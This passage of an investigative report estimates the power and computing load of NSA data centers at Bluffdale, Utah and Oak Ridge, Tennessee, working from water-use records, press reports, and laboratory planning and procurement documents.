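The lower figure is the better one because of a statement the NSA gave for the Standard-Examiner article *Yes, data centers use a lot of water*. City records showed that the site used more than 128 million gallons from June 2021 through May 2022. An NSA spokesperson said the agency had returned more than 34.5 million gallons of this, about 27 percent, to the city in summer or to the Jordan River in winter. Bluffdale's city manager, Mark Reid, said the city used the spent water on the park at City Hall and in a nearby subdivision. If the returned water was what the towers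 drained, C was 128 ÷ 34.5, or about 3.7, and the remaining 93.5 million gallons carried away an average of 27 MW of heat. Before the center opened, Reid had told KSL that new pipes would allow the city to reuse a third of the water. That implies a C of 3, which gives about 25 MW for the 2024–25 total. The result therefore changes little within the plausible range of C.

The 28 to 37 MW of heat in this calculation comes from nearly everything that uses power inside the building, including the pumps, fans and chillers that cool the computers, so it is closer to the site's total load than to its IT load. If the PUE were 1.4, the low end of what Lux Ex Umbra's figures imply for the site at full load, the computers would account for 20 to 26 MW of that heat.

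Even if the computers ran at their design load of 65 MW all year, the towers would need to evaporate only 26.7 kilograms of water a second to remove the heat, or about 610,000 gallons a day. Including drainage at C = 4, they would use about 810,000 gallons a day. An average of 1.7 million gallons a day would carry away 136 MW at C = 4, or 181 MW if all of it evaporated. Both figures exceed the 90 to 95 MW that Lux Ex Umbra estimated for the whole site at full load, including cooling equipment.

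The 1.7 million figure is therefore an upper limit on what the site could draw, with a generous margin. Data Center Knowledge cites city council minutes that describe it as the amount the city can deliver. The pump that supplies the NSA's newer data center at Fort Meade can reportedly move 5 million gallons a day, but DatacenterDynamics noted that the building does not necessarily use that much. At C = 4, an average flow of 5 million gallons a day would remove about 400 MW of heat, which is far too much for a center with less computer floor than Bluffdale.

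The lower planning figures make more sense as averages. A site with 95 MW of total power, cooled entirely by evaporation at C = 4, would need about 1.2 million gallons a day, which matches the projection Carlisle cited. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lux Ex Umbra had used the site's expected water needs to estimate its cooling power. The 510,000 gallons a day in the minimum payment would remove about 41 MW of heat at C = 4, close to the 40 MW that Lux Ex Umbra expected at opening. Both matches are consistent with a plan to open the site at about 40 MW and then expand it. In the site's first months, the NSA used far less water than these figures.

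### What the early readings reveal about the method

The calculation gives a plainly wrong figure for the computers' heat in July 2013. The 6.2 million gallons used that month would have removed 16 MW at C = 4, or 21 MW if all of it evaporated. But the IT load must have been close to zero, because electrical failures were still keeping the NSA from using its machines. In a report carried by WFDD, the agency's spokeswoman said only that the building was ready for installation to begin.

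The water could have gone to several uses. Contractors flush and fill the pipes of a new cooling system, and they often test it with large electric heaters in place of computers. New landscaping also needs watering in July. If testing with heaters used most of the water, the calculation measured real heat, but the heat didn't come from computing. Either way, the 2013 readings are useless as a measure of the NSA's early computer load, and Bamford was right to doubt that the center was fully running.

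The winter readings raise a doubt about Monroe's explanation. If the site had used outside air for cooling whenever the weather allowed, it should have used very little water in January, when Utah is usually cold enough day and night to make evaporation unnecessary. It used 4.9 million gallons, more than in December. Perhaps the NSA was switching on computers and running the cooling towers through the winter, in which case the January figure implies a heat load of about 13 MW at C = 4. But contractors were still working on the building that winter, and a month of testing or a leak could also explain the water use.

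By August 2015 the site had been operating for nearly two years, so testing should have had less effect on its water use. The 6.6 million gallons used that month give 17 MW at C = 4, or 23 MW if all the water evaporated. This is probably one of the more reliable monthly estimates, because in August's heat outside air could have provided little cooling except at night. It suggests that the whole site was still using well below the 40 MW that Lux Ex Umbra had expected at opening.

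Water use then roughly doubled. The Standard-Examiner reported that the site consumed nearly 13 million gallons in May 2022. That implies about 33 MW if the site returned the same share of its water that month as over the whole year. May is cooler than August, so weather cannot explain the increase. The most likely reason is a rise in the computer load, but two single months are not enough to show when it happened.

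### How much heat leaves without water

Dry cooling causes the largest error in the estimate. A dry cooler works like a car radiator: liquid carries the heat to a set of fins and fans blow outside air across them, so no water evaporates. The calculation misses any heat that leaves this way, so the site's true load is higher than the estimate. Cooling towers also lose some heat by warming the air that passes through them, especially in winter, which is another reason to expect an underestimate.

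Wes Swenson runs Novva, a commercial data center in West Jordan, which is in the same valley as Bluffdale and has a similar climate. He told the Standard-Examiner that outside air alone can cool his building for about 4,000 hours a year, when the temperature is below 70 degrees Fahrenheit. If the NSA also ran without evaporation for 4,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, its 126 million gallons would have removed only the heat produced in the other 4,760 hours. The average load would then have been 51 MW at C = 4 or 68 MW with full evaporation, nearly double the basic estimate in each case.

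Monroe's rule of thumb allows for an even higher load. If engineers designed the system for a peak of 1.7 million gallons a day, a fully loaded site would average between 340,000 and 510,000. Bluffdale's recent average of 345,000 is at the bottom of that range, so the site could in principle be fully loaded. But to run at 90 to 95 MW on 126 million gallons a year, it would have to remove about 70 percent of its annual heat by dry cooling.

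Two pieces of evidence suggest that dry cooling did less than that in 2021–22. The NSA said it returned water to the Jordan River during the winter, and a site that had shut off its towers would have had little to drain. Water use was also fairly even across months, with May's 13 million gallons only about a fifth above the monthly average of 10.7 million. If the four months from June to September 2021 each used as much as May did, the other seven averaged 9 million. This estimate is rough because heavier summer use would leave less for the winter, but it is hard to reconcile with a site that used no evaporative cooling for half the year.

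The spokesperson also said in 2022 that the agency was working to replace evaporative systems with dry coolers, which implies that the towers still provided much of the cooling then. They may provide much less now, so the basic estimate of 27 MW for 2021–22 is more reliable than the 28 MW for 2024–25.

Water used by staff and for landscaping causes an error in the other direction, but probably a small one. The NSA planned for 100 to 200 permanent staff. At 50 gallons a day each, a generous figure for people at work, 200 employees would use 3.7 million gallons a year, or 3 percent of the total. Grist reports that Novva used 3 million gallons in 2024–25, two thirds of it on plants. Similar landscaping at Bluffdale would add another 2 percent. Subtracting both uses would lower the 28 MW estimate by less than 2 MW, so they could offset only a small amount of dry cooling.

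### Comparison with other Utah data centers

A simpler method would be to take the ratio of water to electricity at a data center that publishes both and apply it to Bluffdale. Meta runs a campus at Eagle Mountain, about ten miles from the NSA's data center. The city agreed in 2018 to keep the campus's monthly water use confidential, but Meta publishes annual figures. Grist, citing these figures, reports that the campus withdrew more than 35 million gallons of water and used more than a million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024.

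That is about 28.6 kilowatt-hours per gallon. At the same ratio, Bluffdale's 126 million gallons would imply 3.6 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 410 MW. That is far too high for a site the Corps designed for 65 MW of computers. It would mean the NSA needed more than three times as much power as Meta in a building with a fraction of the floor space.

The heat calculation fails just as badly when applied to Meta. Evaporating all 35 million gallons would remove only 10 MW of heat, but the campus averaged about 114 MW. More than 90 percent of its heat must have left without evaporating any water, most likely in outside air that Meta blew through the halls. An estimate based only on Meta's water use would therefore be too low by a factor of 11. So large an error is much less likely for Bluffdale, because the design limits its maximum load and the returned water shows that its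 towers were operating. Still, the comparison shows why 28 MW is better read as a probable minimum than as a central estimate.

Meta's own ratio of electricity to water has not been stable either. Between 2021 and 2024, its water use on a single campus somewhat more than doubled while its electricity use rose nearly fivefold, so the electricity used per gallon about doubled. A ratio from one year at one company would be a poor guide even to that company's later load.

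The public water figures for other data centers show how much water use depends on cooling design. DataBank's older center in Bluffdale, which Swenson helped to plan, has a design capacity of 10 MW and is cooled mainly by recirculating refrigerant. It used 6.9 million gallons in 2021–22, enough to remove at most 2 MW by evaporation. Grist found that in 2024–25 DataBank's whole campus had 2.5 times as much data center space as the NSA but used 7.7 million gallons, about 6 percent of the NSA's total. Novva filled its cooling pipes once, with 55,000 gallons. Someone who compared water use without knowing how these companies cool their machines would conclude that the NSA had many times their computing power.

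Swenson has built data centers in this climate, so his estimate for Novva provides a useful check. He told the Standard-Examiner in 2022 that the company's finished campus would need around 300 million gallons a year if it used evaporative cooling. Novva planned a capacity of 120 MW for the campus. At C = 4, towers that removed 120 MW all year would need about 550 million gallons, or 298 million if they used no water during the 4,000 cool hours. The second figure almost exactly matches Swenson's estimate, though this may be partly luck, since he also said the campus might reach 200 MW and later gave Grist a figure of 250 million gallons.

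At Swenson's ratio of 300 million gallons for 120 MW, Bluffdale's 126 million gallons would imply a load of about 50 MW. This assumes more dry cooling than the evidence for 2021–22 supports, though the NSA could have added dry coolers since then. The public water records therefore fit a total load of about 28 MW with little dry cooling, or about 50 MW with a good deal of it. A load much below 25 MW would be hard to explain unless the site also used a lot of water for something nobody has mentioned.

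### Why the totals hardly changed

The site's annual water use fell from 128 million gallons in 2021–22 to 126 million in 2024–25, while demand for AI computing surged. Removing another 10 MW of heat with towers at C = 4 would have added about 46 million gallons a year, more than a third of the total. The NSA therefore did not add a load of that size and cool it by evaporation while leaving the rest of the site as it was. The water figures do not rule out an expansion that was smaller, cooled another way, or offset by changes elsewhere on the site.

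The NSA could have added the load and cooled it with dry coolers, which remove heat without evaporating water. The agency said in 2022 that it was moving toward them. If evaporation removed all the heat in 2021–22 but only two thirds of it in 2024–25, the site's load would have grown from 27 to about 41 MW with no visible change in water use. At Meta's campus, electricity use rose much faster than water use. Load at Bluffdale could also have fallen slightly, if hotter weather or more frequent draining of the towers used enough extra water to mask the decline.

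Even a constant load would not mean constant computing capacity, since the NSA could have replaced its hardware in the meantime. But flat water use indicates that the site was busy in both periods, because an empty center, or one used only as a backup, would not have evaporated some 90 million gallons a year.

Two more sets of records would narrow the estimate considerably. Monthly totals for a recent year would show how far water use drops in winter, and so how much dry cooling the site does. Records of the water the NSA returns to the city would give C for 2024–25, as the agency's statement did for 2021–22. The city probably has both, since it sells the water and reuses part of what comes back.

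### Utah's 2026 reporting law

A new Utah law will make some data centers' water use public, but it will not apply to Bluffdale. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), or House Bill 76, requires the state to publish each center's withdrawals separately, but only for centers that begin operating on or after July 1, 2026. The bill State Representative Jill Koford first proposed was broader. It would have required data centers to report their use, but the state would have published only combined totals that did not identify any facility, according to Grist. The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting* says that the final bill followed a compromise with operators.

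The law covers sites of at least 10,000 square feet that withdraw 75 acre-feet of water or more a year. The NSA's 126 million gallons are about 387 acre-feet, five times the threshold, so the site is exempt only because of its age. *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*, from the Utah Division of Water Rights, states that centers operating or under construction before July 2026 do not have to report. New machines in the existing halls at Bluffdale would presumably not count as a new data center. An operator that ignores the law faces a fine of up to $100 a day, which would be trivial for a data center of that size.

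Requests to the city therefore remain the only known way to learn how much water the NSA uses. After Bluffdale lost in 2014, it stopped sending such disputes to the state committee. KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel* reported that the city council would hear appeals itself, and anyone it turned down would have to go to court. The city has still released annual totals to reporters at least twice since then, and there is no public sign that the NSA objected as it did in 2014.

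## Press reports on Building 5300 and the classified program at Oak Ridge

Most of what the public knows about a secret NSA computer at Oak Ridge comes from a single article by James Bamford, published in Wired in March 2012, and later accounts mostly repeat it. Bamford had written about the agency since the early 1980s, and the same article made the Bluffdale site widely known. In a summary on the website of Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), a journalists' association, he wrote that he had revealed the Oak Ridge complex "for the first time".

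According to Bamford, the government began a program in 2004 to make computers a thousand times faster and placed it at Oak Ridge, with an open scientific track and a top-secret NSA track. The NSA worked in Building 5300, also called the Multiprogram Research Facility, which he described as a five-story, 214,000-square-foot building finished in 2006 at a cost of $41 million, with a staff of 318. He wrote that the staff had built a machine faster than the laboratory's public supercomputer and designed it to attack particular ciphers. The NSA then wanted two connected buildings totaling 260,000 square feet, which would eventually use about 200 MW.

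In *Exposed*, a Democracy Now! interview that month, Bamford said that Bluffdale would store the intercepted messages and Oak Ridge would supply a computer fast enough to search them for patterns that help to break codes. If he was right, the heavier computing was planned for Tennessee, in a much smaller building than the one in Utah.

Bamford's sources for Oak Ridge were weaker than those for the rest of the article. He quoted people by name on eavesdropping, including William Binney and a former intercept operator, Adrienne Kinne, and told the interviewers that these sources were risking jail by speaking openly. But he relied on former officials who would not give their names for his account of the secret computer. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, denied parts of the article when Representative Hank Johnson questioned him in Congress, but in the exchange that Democracy Now! broadcast,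 the two men discussed the interception of Americans' communications and did not mention Oak Ridge.

### The building in the laboratory's own documents

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facilities*, an archived web page, gives the size of Building 5300 as 214,000 square feet and says that work began in February 2005. Ware Malcomb's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL)*, a page by an architecture firm that worked on the building, gives 218,000, a difference too small to matter. The reported completion date is also consistent with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ten-Year Site Plan* (2007). This internal planning document, dated July 2007, describes the building as finished "this year", which could mean late 2006 if the planners were counting in fiscal years.

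The laboratory described the building's purpose quite differently than Bamford did. Its web page listed analysis of weapons of mass destruction, nonproliferation, cyber security, geospatial analysis, research on heat and fluid flow, and the development of inorganic membranes. The building has chemical, biological and electronics laboratories, workshops, and a 400-seat auditorium. The list includes neither a supercomputer nor code-breaking, but it ends with "myriad special activities" for which other buildings were unsuitable. The laboratory also acknowledged that the building housed classified projects for outside customers, so its account does not rule out a secret computer there.

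In its 2007 planning documents, the laboratory placed Building 5300 under arms control and nonproliferation. The main customers for that work were the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Annual Lab Plan* (2008) listed the building under both arms control and computational science and engineering. The second entry lists it with Building 5600, home of the public supercomputers. This is the best official evidence that Building 5300 had a significant computing role, and the laboratory published it four years before Bamford's article. It doesn't identify the customer or the kind of computer.

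If Bamford's figure of $41 million is correct, Building 5300 cost about $190 per square foot, which is reasonable for offices and laboratories but very low for a supercomputer center. In 2007 the laboratory was planning a public computing building of only 26,000 square feet with 20 MW of power and cooling, and expected to pay $85 million to $91 million for it, or more than $3,000 per square foot and about $4.4 million per megawatt. At that rate $41 million would have bought about 9 MW and left nothing for the other 200,000 square feet. Either Building 5300 opened with a modest power supply, or someone paid for its electrical plant separately. The second is quite possible, since outside sponsors pay for the equipment their projects need.

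### The DARPA program

Bamford's thousandfold speed-up refers to High Productivity Computing Systems, a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2002 to about 2010. DARPA pays companies and universities to develop military technology. It led this program on behalf of several agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the NSA, whose participation was public. The aim was a machine that could perform several petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) and that industry could afford. The program was named for "productivity" because DARPA wanted scientists to spend less time getting their programs to run on huge machines, and the companies developed new programming languages as well as hardware.

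DARPA paid a group of companies for initial studies, kept Cray, IBM and Sun Microsystems for a second phase, and in November 2006 chose Cray and IBM to build prototypes, with contracts of about $250 million and $244 million respectively. IBM worked with twelve universities and Los Alamos National Laboratory on a design called PERCS and began selling it as the Power 775 in 2011. Bamford described Cray's design, Cascade, as the NSA's next step after the machine in Building 5300, but Cray released it commercially as the XC30 in November 2012, eight months after his article appeared.

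The dates do not fully fit Bamford's account of one program with two tracks. The public machine in his account is Jaguar, a Cray XT5 that became the world's fastest computer in 2009. Jaguar grew out of a series of open-science computers, funded by the Energy Department, that Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced in 2004. The plan was to expand an existing Cray to 20 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), add a 20-teraflop machine based on Cray's Red Storm design in 2005, and reach 250 teraflops in 2007. The Energy Department also paid for Jaguar, which used an older Cray design, and neither of DARPA's prototypes existed when Jaguar took the record.

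The same applies to a secret machine built before or around 2009. It cannot have been a finished Cascade, and Bamford thought it was probably similar to Jaguar. He seems to have treated two efforts as one because they shared a manufacturer and some sponsors. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect his main claim that the NSA had a large computer in Building 5300, but it makes DARPA's spending poor evidence for that computer. The program shows what the NSA wanted and what it could have bought from late 2012 on, but there is no public record of a Cascade machine in the building.

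### Speed and code-breaking

The claim that the NSA's computer was faster than Jaguar comes entirely from the unnamed officials, and it is hard to interpret even if true. Scientific simulations need the floating-point arithmetic that FLOP/s measures, but breaking a cipher mostly takes operations on whole numbers and single bits. A machine built to break one cipher could be many times faster than Jaguar at that task and useless for simulating the climate or training a neural network. Bamford wrote that the NSA had modified its machine specifically for code-breaking, so "faster" may refer only to code-breaking speed.

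Bamford's units are also unreliable in places. In the summary for IRE, he wrote that the agency was working toward "zetaflop speeds", which he defined as a billion billion operations a second. That is 10^18, or an exaflop, and a zettaflop is a thousand times more. He almost certainly meant an exaflop, because that was the goal the laboratory and other supercomputing centers were discussing at the time.

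Bamford told Democracy Now! that the NSA used its computers for "brute force", and his article named the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most internet traffic, as a possible target. Brute force in the strict sense means trying every key, which cannot work against AES. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. Even if an exaflop machine could test one key with every operation, which is far too generous an assumption, it would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 11 trillion years. A zettaflop machine would need 11 billion years. The exaflop machine could try every key of the Data Encryption Standard, the 56-bit cipher that AES replaced, in less than a tenth of a second.

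Any breakthrough against AES would therefore have needed a mathematical shortcut, and a larger computer would only have helped to exploit it. Bamford's description of searching large amounts of data for patterns is closer to how such an attack might work. An official told him that the NSA expected the breakthrough to let it crack the encryption then in public use, and that the agency briefed only the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees and their staff directors. If the briefings were that limited, very few people outside the agency could have confirmed or corrected what he had heard.

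The documents that Edward Snowden leaked the following year support part of this. The intelligence budget that The Washington Post published in August 2013 includes a statement by James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, that the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". This is consistent with a large code-breaking program, but the statement doesn't identify a machine or a site. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported from other documents that the NSA used supercomputers against encryption, but also relied heavily on bypassing the mathematics by obtaining keys, working with companies, and weakening standards and products before they reached customers.

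A leaked NSA document that Der Spiegel published in December 2014 is evidence against the most dramatic reading of Bamford's article, that the agency could read AES at will. In it, the NSA described ciphers of this type as difficult to attack and wrote that it had "only a handful of in-house techniques". The official may have been describing success against weaker systems, or hopes that did not work out. None of the best-known stories based on Snowden's documents describes a machine in Building 5300, so they add nothing to Bamford's account of its size and speed.

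### Estimating the secret machine from the public one

The laboratory publishes so much about its open supercomputers that they might serve as a guide to the classified one. The method takes the public building's ratios of floor space, power and speed and applies them to whatever is known about Building 5300. There are good reasons to try this. The two buildings stand on the same campus, few companies can build machines of this size, and in 2008 the laboratory planned improvements to electricity and chilled water for its computing buildings as a group, including Building 5300.

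According to the 2004 announcement, the public building would have 170,000 square feet, with 40,000 for computers and room for 400 staff. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Computing Resources*, which dates from several years later, gives it more than 25 MW of power and a PUE of 1.25. Applied to Building 5300, these figures give:

1. Computer floor: 214,000 × 40,000 ÷ 170,000 = about 50,000 square feet
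2. Power: 50,000 × 25 MW ÷ 40,000 = about 31 MW
3. IT load: 31 ÷ 1.25 = about 25 MW

TOP500 lists Jaguar in 2009 at about 1.76 petaflops and 7 MW. At that efficiency, 25 MW would run a machine of about 6 petaflops, more than three times as fast as Jaguar. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two buildings devote the same share of their floor to computers, so it is only weak support for Bamford's officials. The laboratory described Building 5300 as full of laboratories, workshops and training rooms. An estimate from the construction cost gives about 9 MW in total, or 7 MW of IT load, which would run a machine about as fast as Jaguar. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three, though both start from true or at least plausible facts.

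The laboratory's total electricity use provides a check on the 31 MW estimate. In the 2007 site plan, the laboratory put its demand at 40 MW. It also described a December 2005 emergency plan to cut demand by 60 percent, to 10 MW, which implies that the whole laboratory was then using about 25 MW. Demand therefore rose by about 15 MW in the period when Building 5300 opened, but that increase also included the growth of the public supercomputers and the start of the Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator that uses a great deal of power. Unless the laboratory left its classified load out of the total, Building 5300 must have been using much less than 15 MW in mid-2007. The 31 MW estimate, if it has any value, describes what the building might have used later.

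Better ratios would not fix a further weakness of the method, which is that Jaguar's 4 MW per petaflop applies only to general-purpose machines like it. A public supercomputer has to serve hundreds of scientists with different problems, so its owner buys general-purpose chips and publishes the results of a standard speed test. The NSA could have bought the same machine, cabinets of custom chips that do one thing, or a mixture. Jaguar's ratio does give a rough limit on the efficiency of the general-purpose technology of the day, since the NSA is unlikely to have had ordinary processors several times as efficient as the ones Cray was selling to everyone else.

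### The plan for a 200 MW building

Bamford's last claim, about the NSA's next computing center, is the easiest to compare with official documents. His figure of 260,000 square feet matches the laboratory's 2008 plan, which proposed a Multiprogram Computational Data Center with 230,000 square feet for computers and the rest for offices. The laboratory wanted private investors to finance the building and hoped to have the first 50,000 square feet ready in fiscal 2010. It also expected to install an exascale computer (one that reaches an exaflop) in 2018, the year Bamford gave.

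Bamford presented the center as an NSA project for developing a secret machine, but the laboratory wrote that the center would support "classified and unclassified" computing for several agencies. The laboratory also said publicly that it needed the space because it expected to outgrow the computer room in Building 5600 by 2011. The NSA may well have been the main classified customer, but the laboratory's plan does not name it. The laboratory put the center's electrical and cooling capacity at 20 MW, a tenth of Bamford's figure.

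A misplaced zero is unlikely to explain the gap, because whoever prepared Bamford's figures had worked out the power and the cooling together. Bamford wrote that the center would need 60,000 tons of cooling equipment. Some later accounts have treated this as the weight of the machinery, but a ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts. Sixty thousand tons can remove about 211 MW of heat, which is about what a 200 MW building would need. The laboratory's public computing building has nearly the same ratio, with 6,600 tons for its 25 MW.

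The two numbers more likely describe different stages. Bamford drew partly on a presentation to Energy Department employees in 2009, a year after the laboratory's plan, and he wrote that the center would use 200 MW "eventually". Twenty megawatts spread over 230,000 square feet of computers would have been only 87 watts per square foot, which is very little. Over the first 50,000 square feet, it comes to 400 watts per square foot, which is sensible for the time. The full floor would need 92 MW at that density, or 144 MW at the public building's 625 watts per square foot. So 200 MW was ambitious but feasible for a plan that allowed for denser machines later.

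In 2007 the laboratory's planners expected demand across the whole site to rise from 40 to 100 MW within two years, and they were already worried that power and chilled water had not kept up with the computers. A 200 MW center would have tripled even the higher figure. Bamford's number is best treated as a possible final design capacity that somebody proposed around 2009, not as evidence of how much power the NSA has ever used at Oak Ridge.

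The center does not appear to have been built as either account describes. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Building an Exascale-Class Data Center* (2020) reports that the laboratory installed its first exascale machine, Frontier, in the rebuilt room that had held its earlier supercomputer Titan. Frontier runs on 30 MW and covers about 7,300 square feet, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Super construction at super scale*, so the planners of 2008 had greatly overestimated the floor space that one exascale machine would need. A customer with several machines might still have wanted the larger building.

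Oak Ridge National Laboratory now plans a Government Computing Facility of about 329,000 square feet. It would be larger than the abandoned center but would have at most half the 200 MW that Bamford reported. The site is in Melton Valley, away from the East Campus, and the facility's purpose is entirely classified. The plan could have grown out of the 2008 proposal, but no public document connects the two.

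## Power and procurement records at Oak Ridge

In September 2013, eighteen months after Bamford's article, the Department of Energy stated in a *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) needed more electricity for a national security computer. The department wanted to give the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that supplies the region's power, the use of about 15 acres in Bethel Valley, where the laboratory has its main campus. TVA would build a 161-kilovolt substation there, with lines to feed it, to power "computational facilities needed for a computer system being utilized for national security purposes".

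The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their projects. A categorical exclusion is a short finding that a project needs no full study because it belongs to a routine class, in this case property transfers, substations and power lines. Much of the two-page form concerns rare plants, archaeology and a ban on felling trees while bats are roosting. Officials had no reason to exaggerate the importance of a computer in such a document, so the stated purpose is credible. They also had no reason to go into technical detail, and the form doesn't give a megawatt figure or identify a building or sponsor. The words "being utilized" suggest that a machine was already running in 2013, unless the official who wrote them was careless.

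The substation may not have been intended only for the classified computer. In *The Impact of ORNL's HPC Power Load Swings on the TVA Infrastructure*, Rogers (2013), who was director of operations at the laboratory's public computing center, described a plan to add 20 MW for an open-science supercomputer between 2014 and 2016, using several substations and power routes. The department did not mention that project in the form, but one substation could serve both computers. The substation's rating, even if known, would therefore only be an upper limit on the power the classified computer could draw from it.

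### What 161 kilovolts can show

In the three-phase systems that utilities use, the power a line carries is its voltage times its current times 1.73. At 161 kilovolts, 250 amperes deliver about 70 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and 1,000 amperes deliver about 280. For a computer center, an MVA is nearly the same as a megawatt. The current is limited by the size of the wires and transformers, which the form does not describe.

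Supply voltage is a poor guide to capacity, as other equipment in the area shows. Pine Ridge, a substation that TVA built for the nearby Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, also takes power at 161 kilovolts and has a capacity of 70 MVA, according to Oak Ridge Today. The same voltage serves the whole Oak Ridge Reservation, the federal land that includes both the plant and the laboratory. *Electric Power Availability at ORNL* (Neumeyer 2000) summarized 1993 data showing that the reservation had 800 MVA of installed substation capacity and used 125 MVA. Its use had once reached 2,200 MVA, presumably in the decades when it enriched uranium.

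The voltage does not prove that the new load was large, either. TVA already supplied the laboratory through three separate 161-kilovolt lines, according to Rogers, so it would probably have used that voltage for a new load of almost any size.

TVA's environmental record for the construction work, which the department cites by its tracking number, 28515, may include a megawatt rating, but TVA does not appear to have published it. The closest thing to a public TVA figure is in Rogers' talk. Around 2008, TVA modeled the laboratory as a constant load of 26 MW, although the laboratory's planners had put its demand at 40 MW the year before. Rogers also reported a simulation in which a 30 MW load at the laboratory switched on and off dozens of times a second without setting off the protective relays on TVA's lines. The grid could therefore tolerate sudden swings of that size, but the simulation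 did not measure how much power the new substation could deliver.

### The Government Computing Facility

The fact sheet from Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives an official power figure of 70 to 100 MW for the planned Government Computing Facility. The 329,000-square-foot building in Melton Valley, Building 7680, would have a two-story data center, with electrical and mechanical equipment on the first floor and two data halls on the second. An adjoining three-story section would hold operators, researchers and support staff.

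The building must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, the standard for places where people handle sensitive compartmented information. A person needs approval for the particular subject, as well as an ordinary security clearance, to read this intelligence.

The laboratory does not explain the range of 70 to 100 MW. It could refer to two stages, like the 30 and 65 MW at Bluffdale, or the design may have been unfinished. It is also unclear whether the figure includes electricity for cooling. If it is the total supply, and the building matches the PUE of 1.25 at the public computing center, the computers would get 56 to 80 MW. If it covers only the computers, the site would need 88 to 125 MW in total at the same PUE. Floor space is unlikely to be the constraint, because at the density of Frontier, the laboratory's public exascale machine, 100 MW of computers would fit into about 24,000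 square feet.

The schedule slipped early. ORNL's *Upcoming Architect-Engineering Services Opportunities* (2025) listed the request for design proposals for December 2025. That month, *Architect-Engineering Design Support Opportunities* (Hill, Shillings and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for design firms, moved the request to February 2026 and gave April as the expected date for choosing a firm. It valued the design work at $20 million and described a building of about 300,000 square feet, slightly smaller than the current plan.

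ORNL announced a construction contract worth an estimated $200 million. It expected to issue the solicitation in October 2026 and award the contract in March 2027, and it invited builders to an online briefing in May.

There is no public sign that the solicitation has been issued. On November 20, 2026, ORNL's online list of business opportunities had no entry for the facility. The list still included several purchases with expected issue dates in October, so the laboratory does not seem to remove entries as soon as their dates pass. It may have sent the solicitation directly to firms on its bid list, which would make sense for a secure building, or withdrawn the project to revise it. October was an ambitious date in any case, only six months after the planned choice of a designer.

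In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department was not accepting the proposals it had sought for private data centers on the reservation and had turned to sites in Ohio and Kentucky. The Government Computing Facility is a separate project, so this decision is not evidence that the facility has been canceled.

### Who the sponsor might be

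The laboratory calls the facility a strategic partnership project, so someone outside the Energy Department is paying for it, and the department's own nuclear weapons programs are unlikely sponsors. The label rules out little else. The Department of Energy (2007) described such projects, then called Work for Others, as a service to other federal agencies that ranged from basic research to the manufacture of special materials.

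The case for the NSA is circumstantial but fairly strong. Few agencies could use 70 to 100 MW of computing. The security standard suggests an organization that works with intelligence, and the stated purpose, research to support data analysis, would suit an agency that collects communications on a very large scale. If the press reports on Building 5300 are right, the NSA has had a computing program at the laboratory for about twenty years and could expand there without finding a new host.

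But all of this would fit other sponsors too. Every US intelligence agency handles sensitive compartmented information, as do many military commands, and analyzing satellite images can also take a great deal of computing. In the fact sheet, the laboratory says its classified computing serves "defense, intelligence, and strategic deterrence" and promises "multi-level security", which usually means that people with different clearances can use the same systems. Several agencies could therefore share the building, as the laboratory proposed for the center it planned in 2008. The NSA has its own data centers at Bluffdale and Fort Meade, so it does not depend on Oak Ridge for space.

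The argument from history also relies heavily on unnamed officials cited by Bamford. The NSA is the leading candidate, but no public document connects it to Building 7680. Counting the facility's 70 to 100 MW as NSA capacity is an assumption, and the facility may never be built.

### What $200 million would buy

$200 million for 70 to 100 MW works out to between $2.0 million and $2.9 million per megawatt, which is too little for a complete data center, even at old prices. In 2007 the laboratory expected to pay about $4.4 million per megawatt for a public computing building. At that rate the Government Computing Facility would cost $308 million to $440 million, and $200 million would buy only 45 MW.

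Bluffdale cost far more, at $1.2 billion for 65 MW of computers, or about $18 million per megawatt. It is a less suitable comparison because the price included extensive support space and full backup power, which a research computer may not need. But both figures are more than a decade old, and construction has become more expensive since, so current prices would make the shortfall larger.

The cost per square foot looks more normal. At $200 million for 329,000 square feet, it is about $610, roughly three times the reported figure for Building 5300 but less than a fifth of the laboratory's 2007 estimate for a public building packed with electrical and cooling equipment. That would be believable for a secure building with offices and only part of its heavy equipment.

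The contract therefore probably covers the structure and some of the electrical and cooling plant, and the laboratory or the sponsor would buy the rest separately. The laboratory filed the notice under the federal industry code for commercial and institutional building construction, which is consistent with this. The builder might instead install a first stage of perhaps 40 MW and leave room for more. The $200 million could also be a placeholder, since it is exactly ten times the $20 million for design.

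A grid connection would use up a good part of the money if the contract included one. Pine Ridge cost $60 million for 70 MVA. Oak Ridge Today reported that city officials expected to spend $13 million on a substation and lines for a nuclear fuel plant that needs 32 to 35 MW. At those rates, a connection for 70 to 100 MW would cost between $26 million and $86 million. The laboratory also expected to award a $10 million agreement for high-voltage electrical work in late 2026, in the same month as the construction contract, but it has not said which buildings the work is for.

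The contract almost certainly does not include the computers. BidBanana's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026), a copy of the laboratory's request to lenders, lists the hardware for a single public supercomputer, Discovery, at $350 million to $450 million. Most of the spending on the Government Computing Facility would therefore have to go through other contracts, some of which may be secret.

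### Job notices and computer purchases

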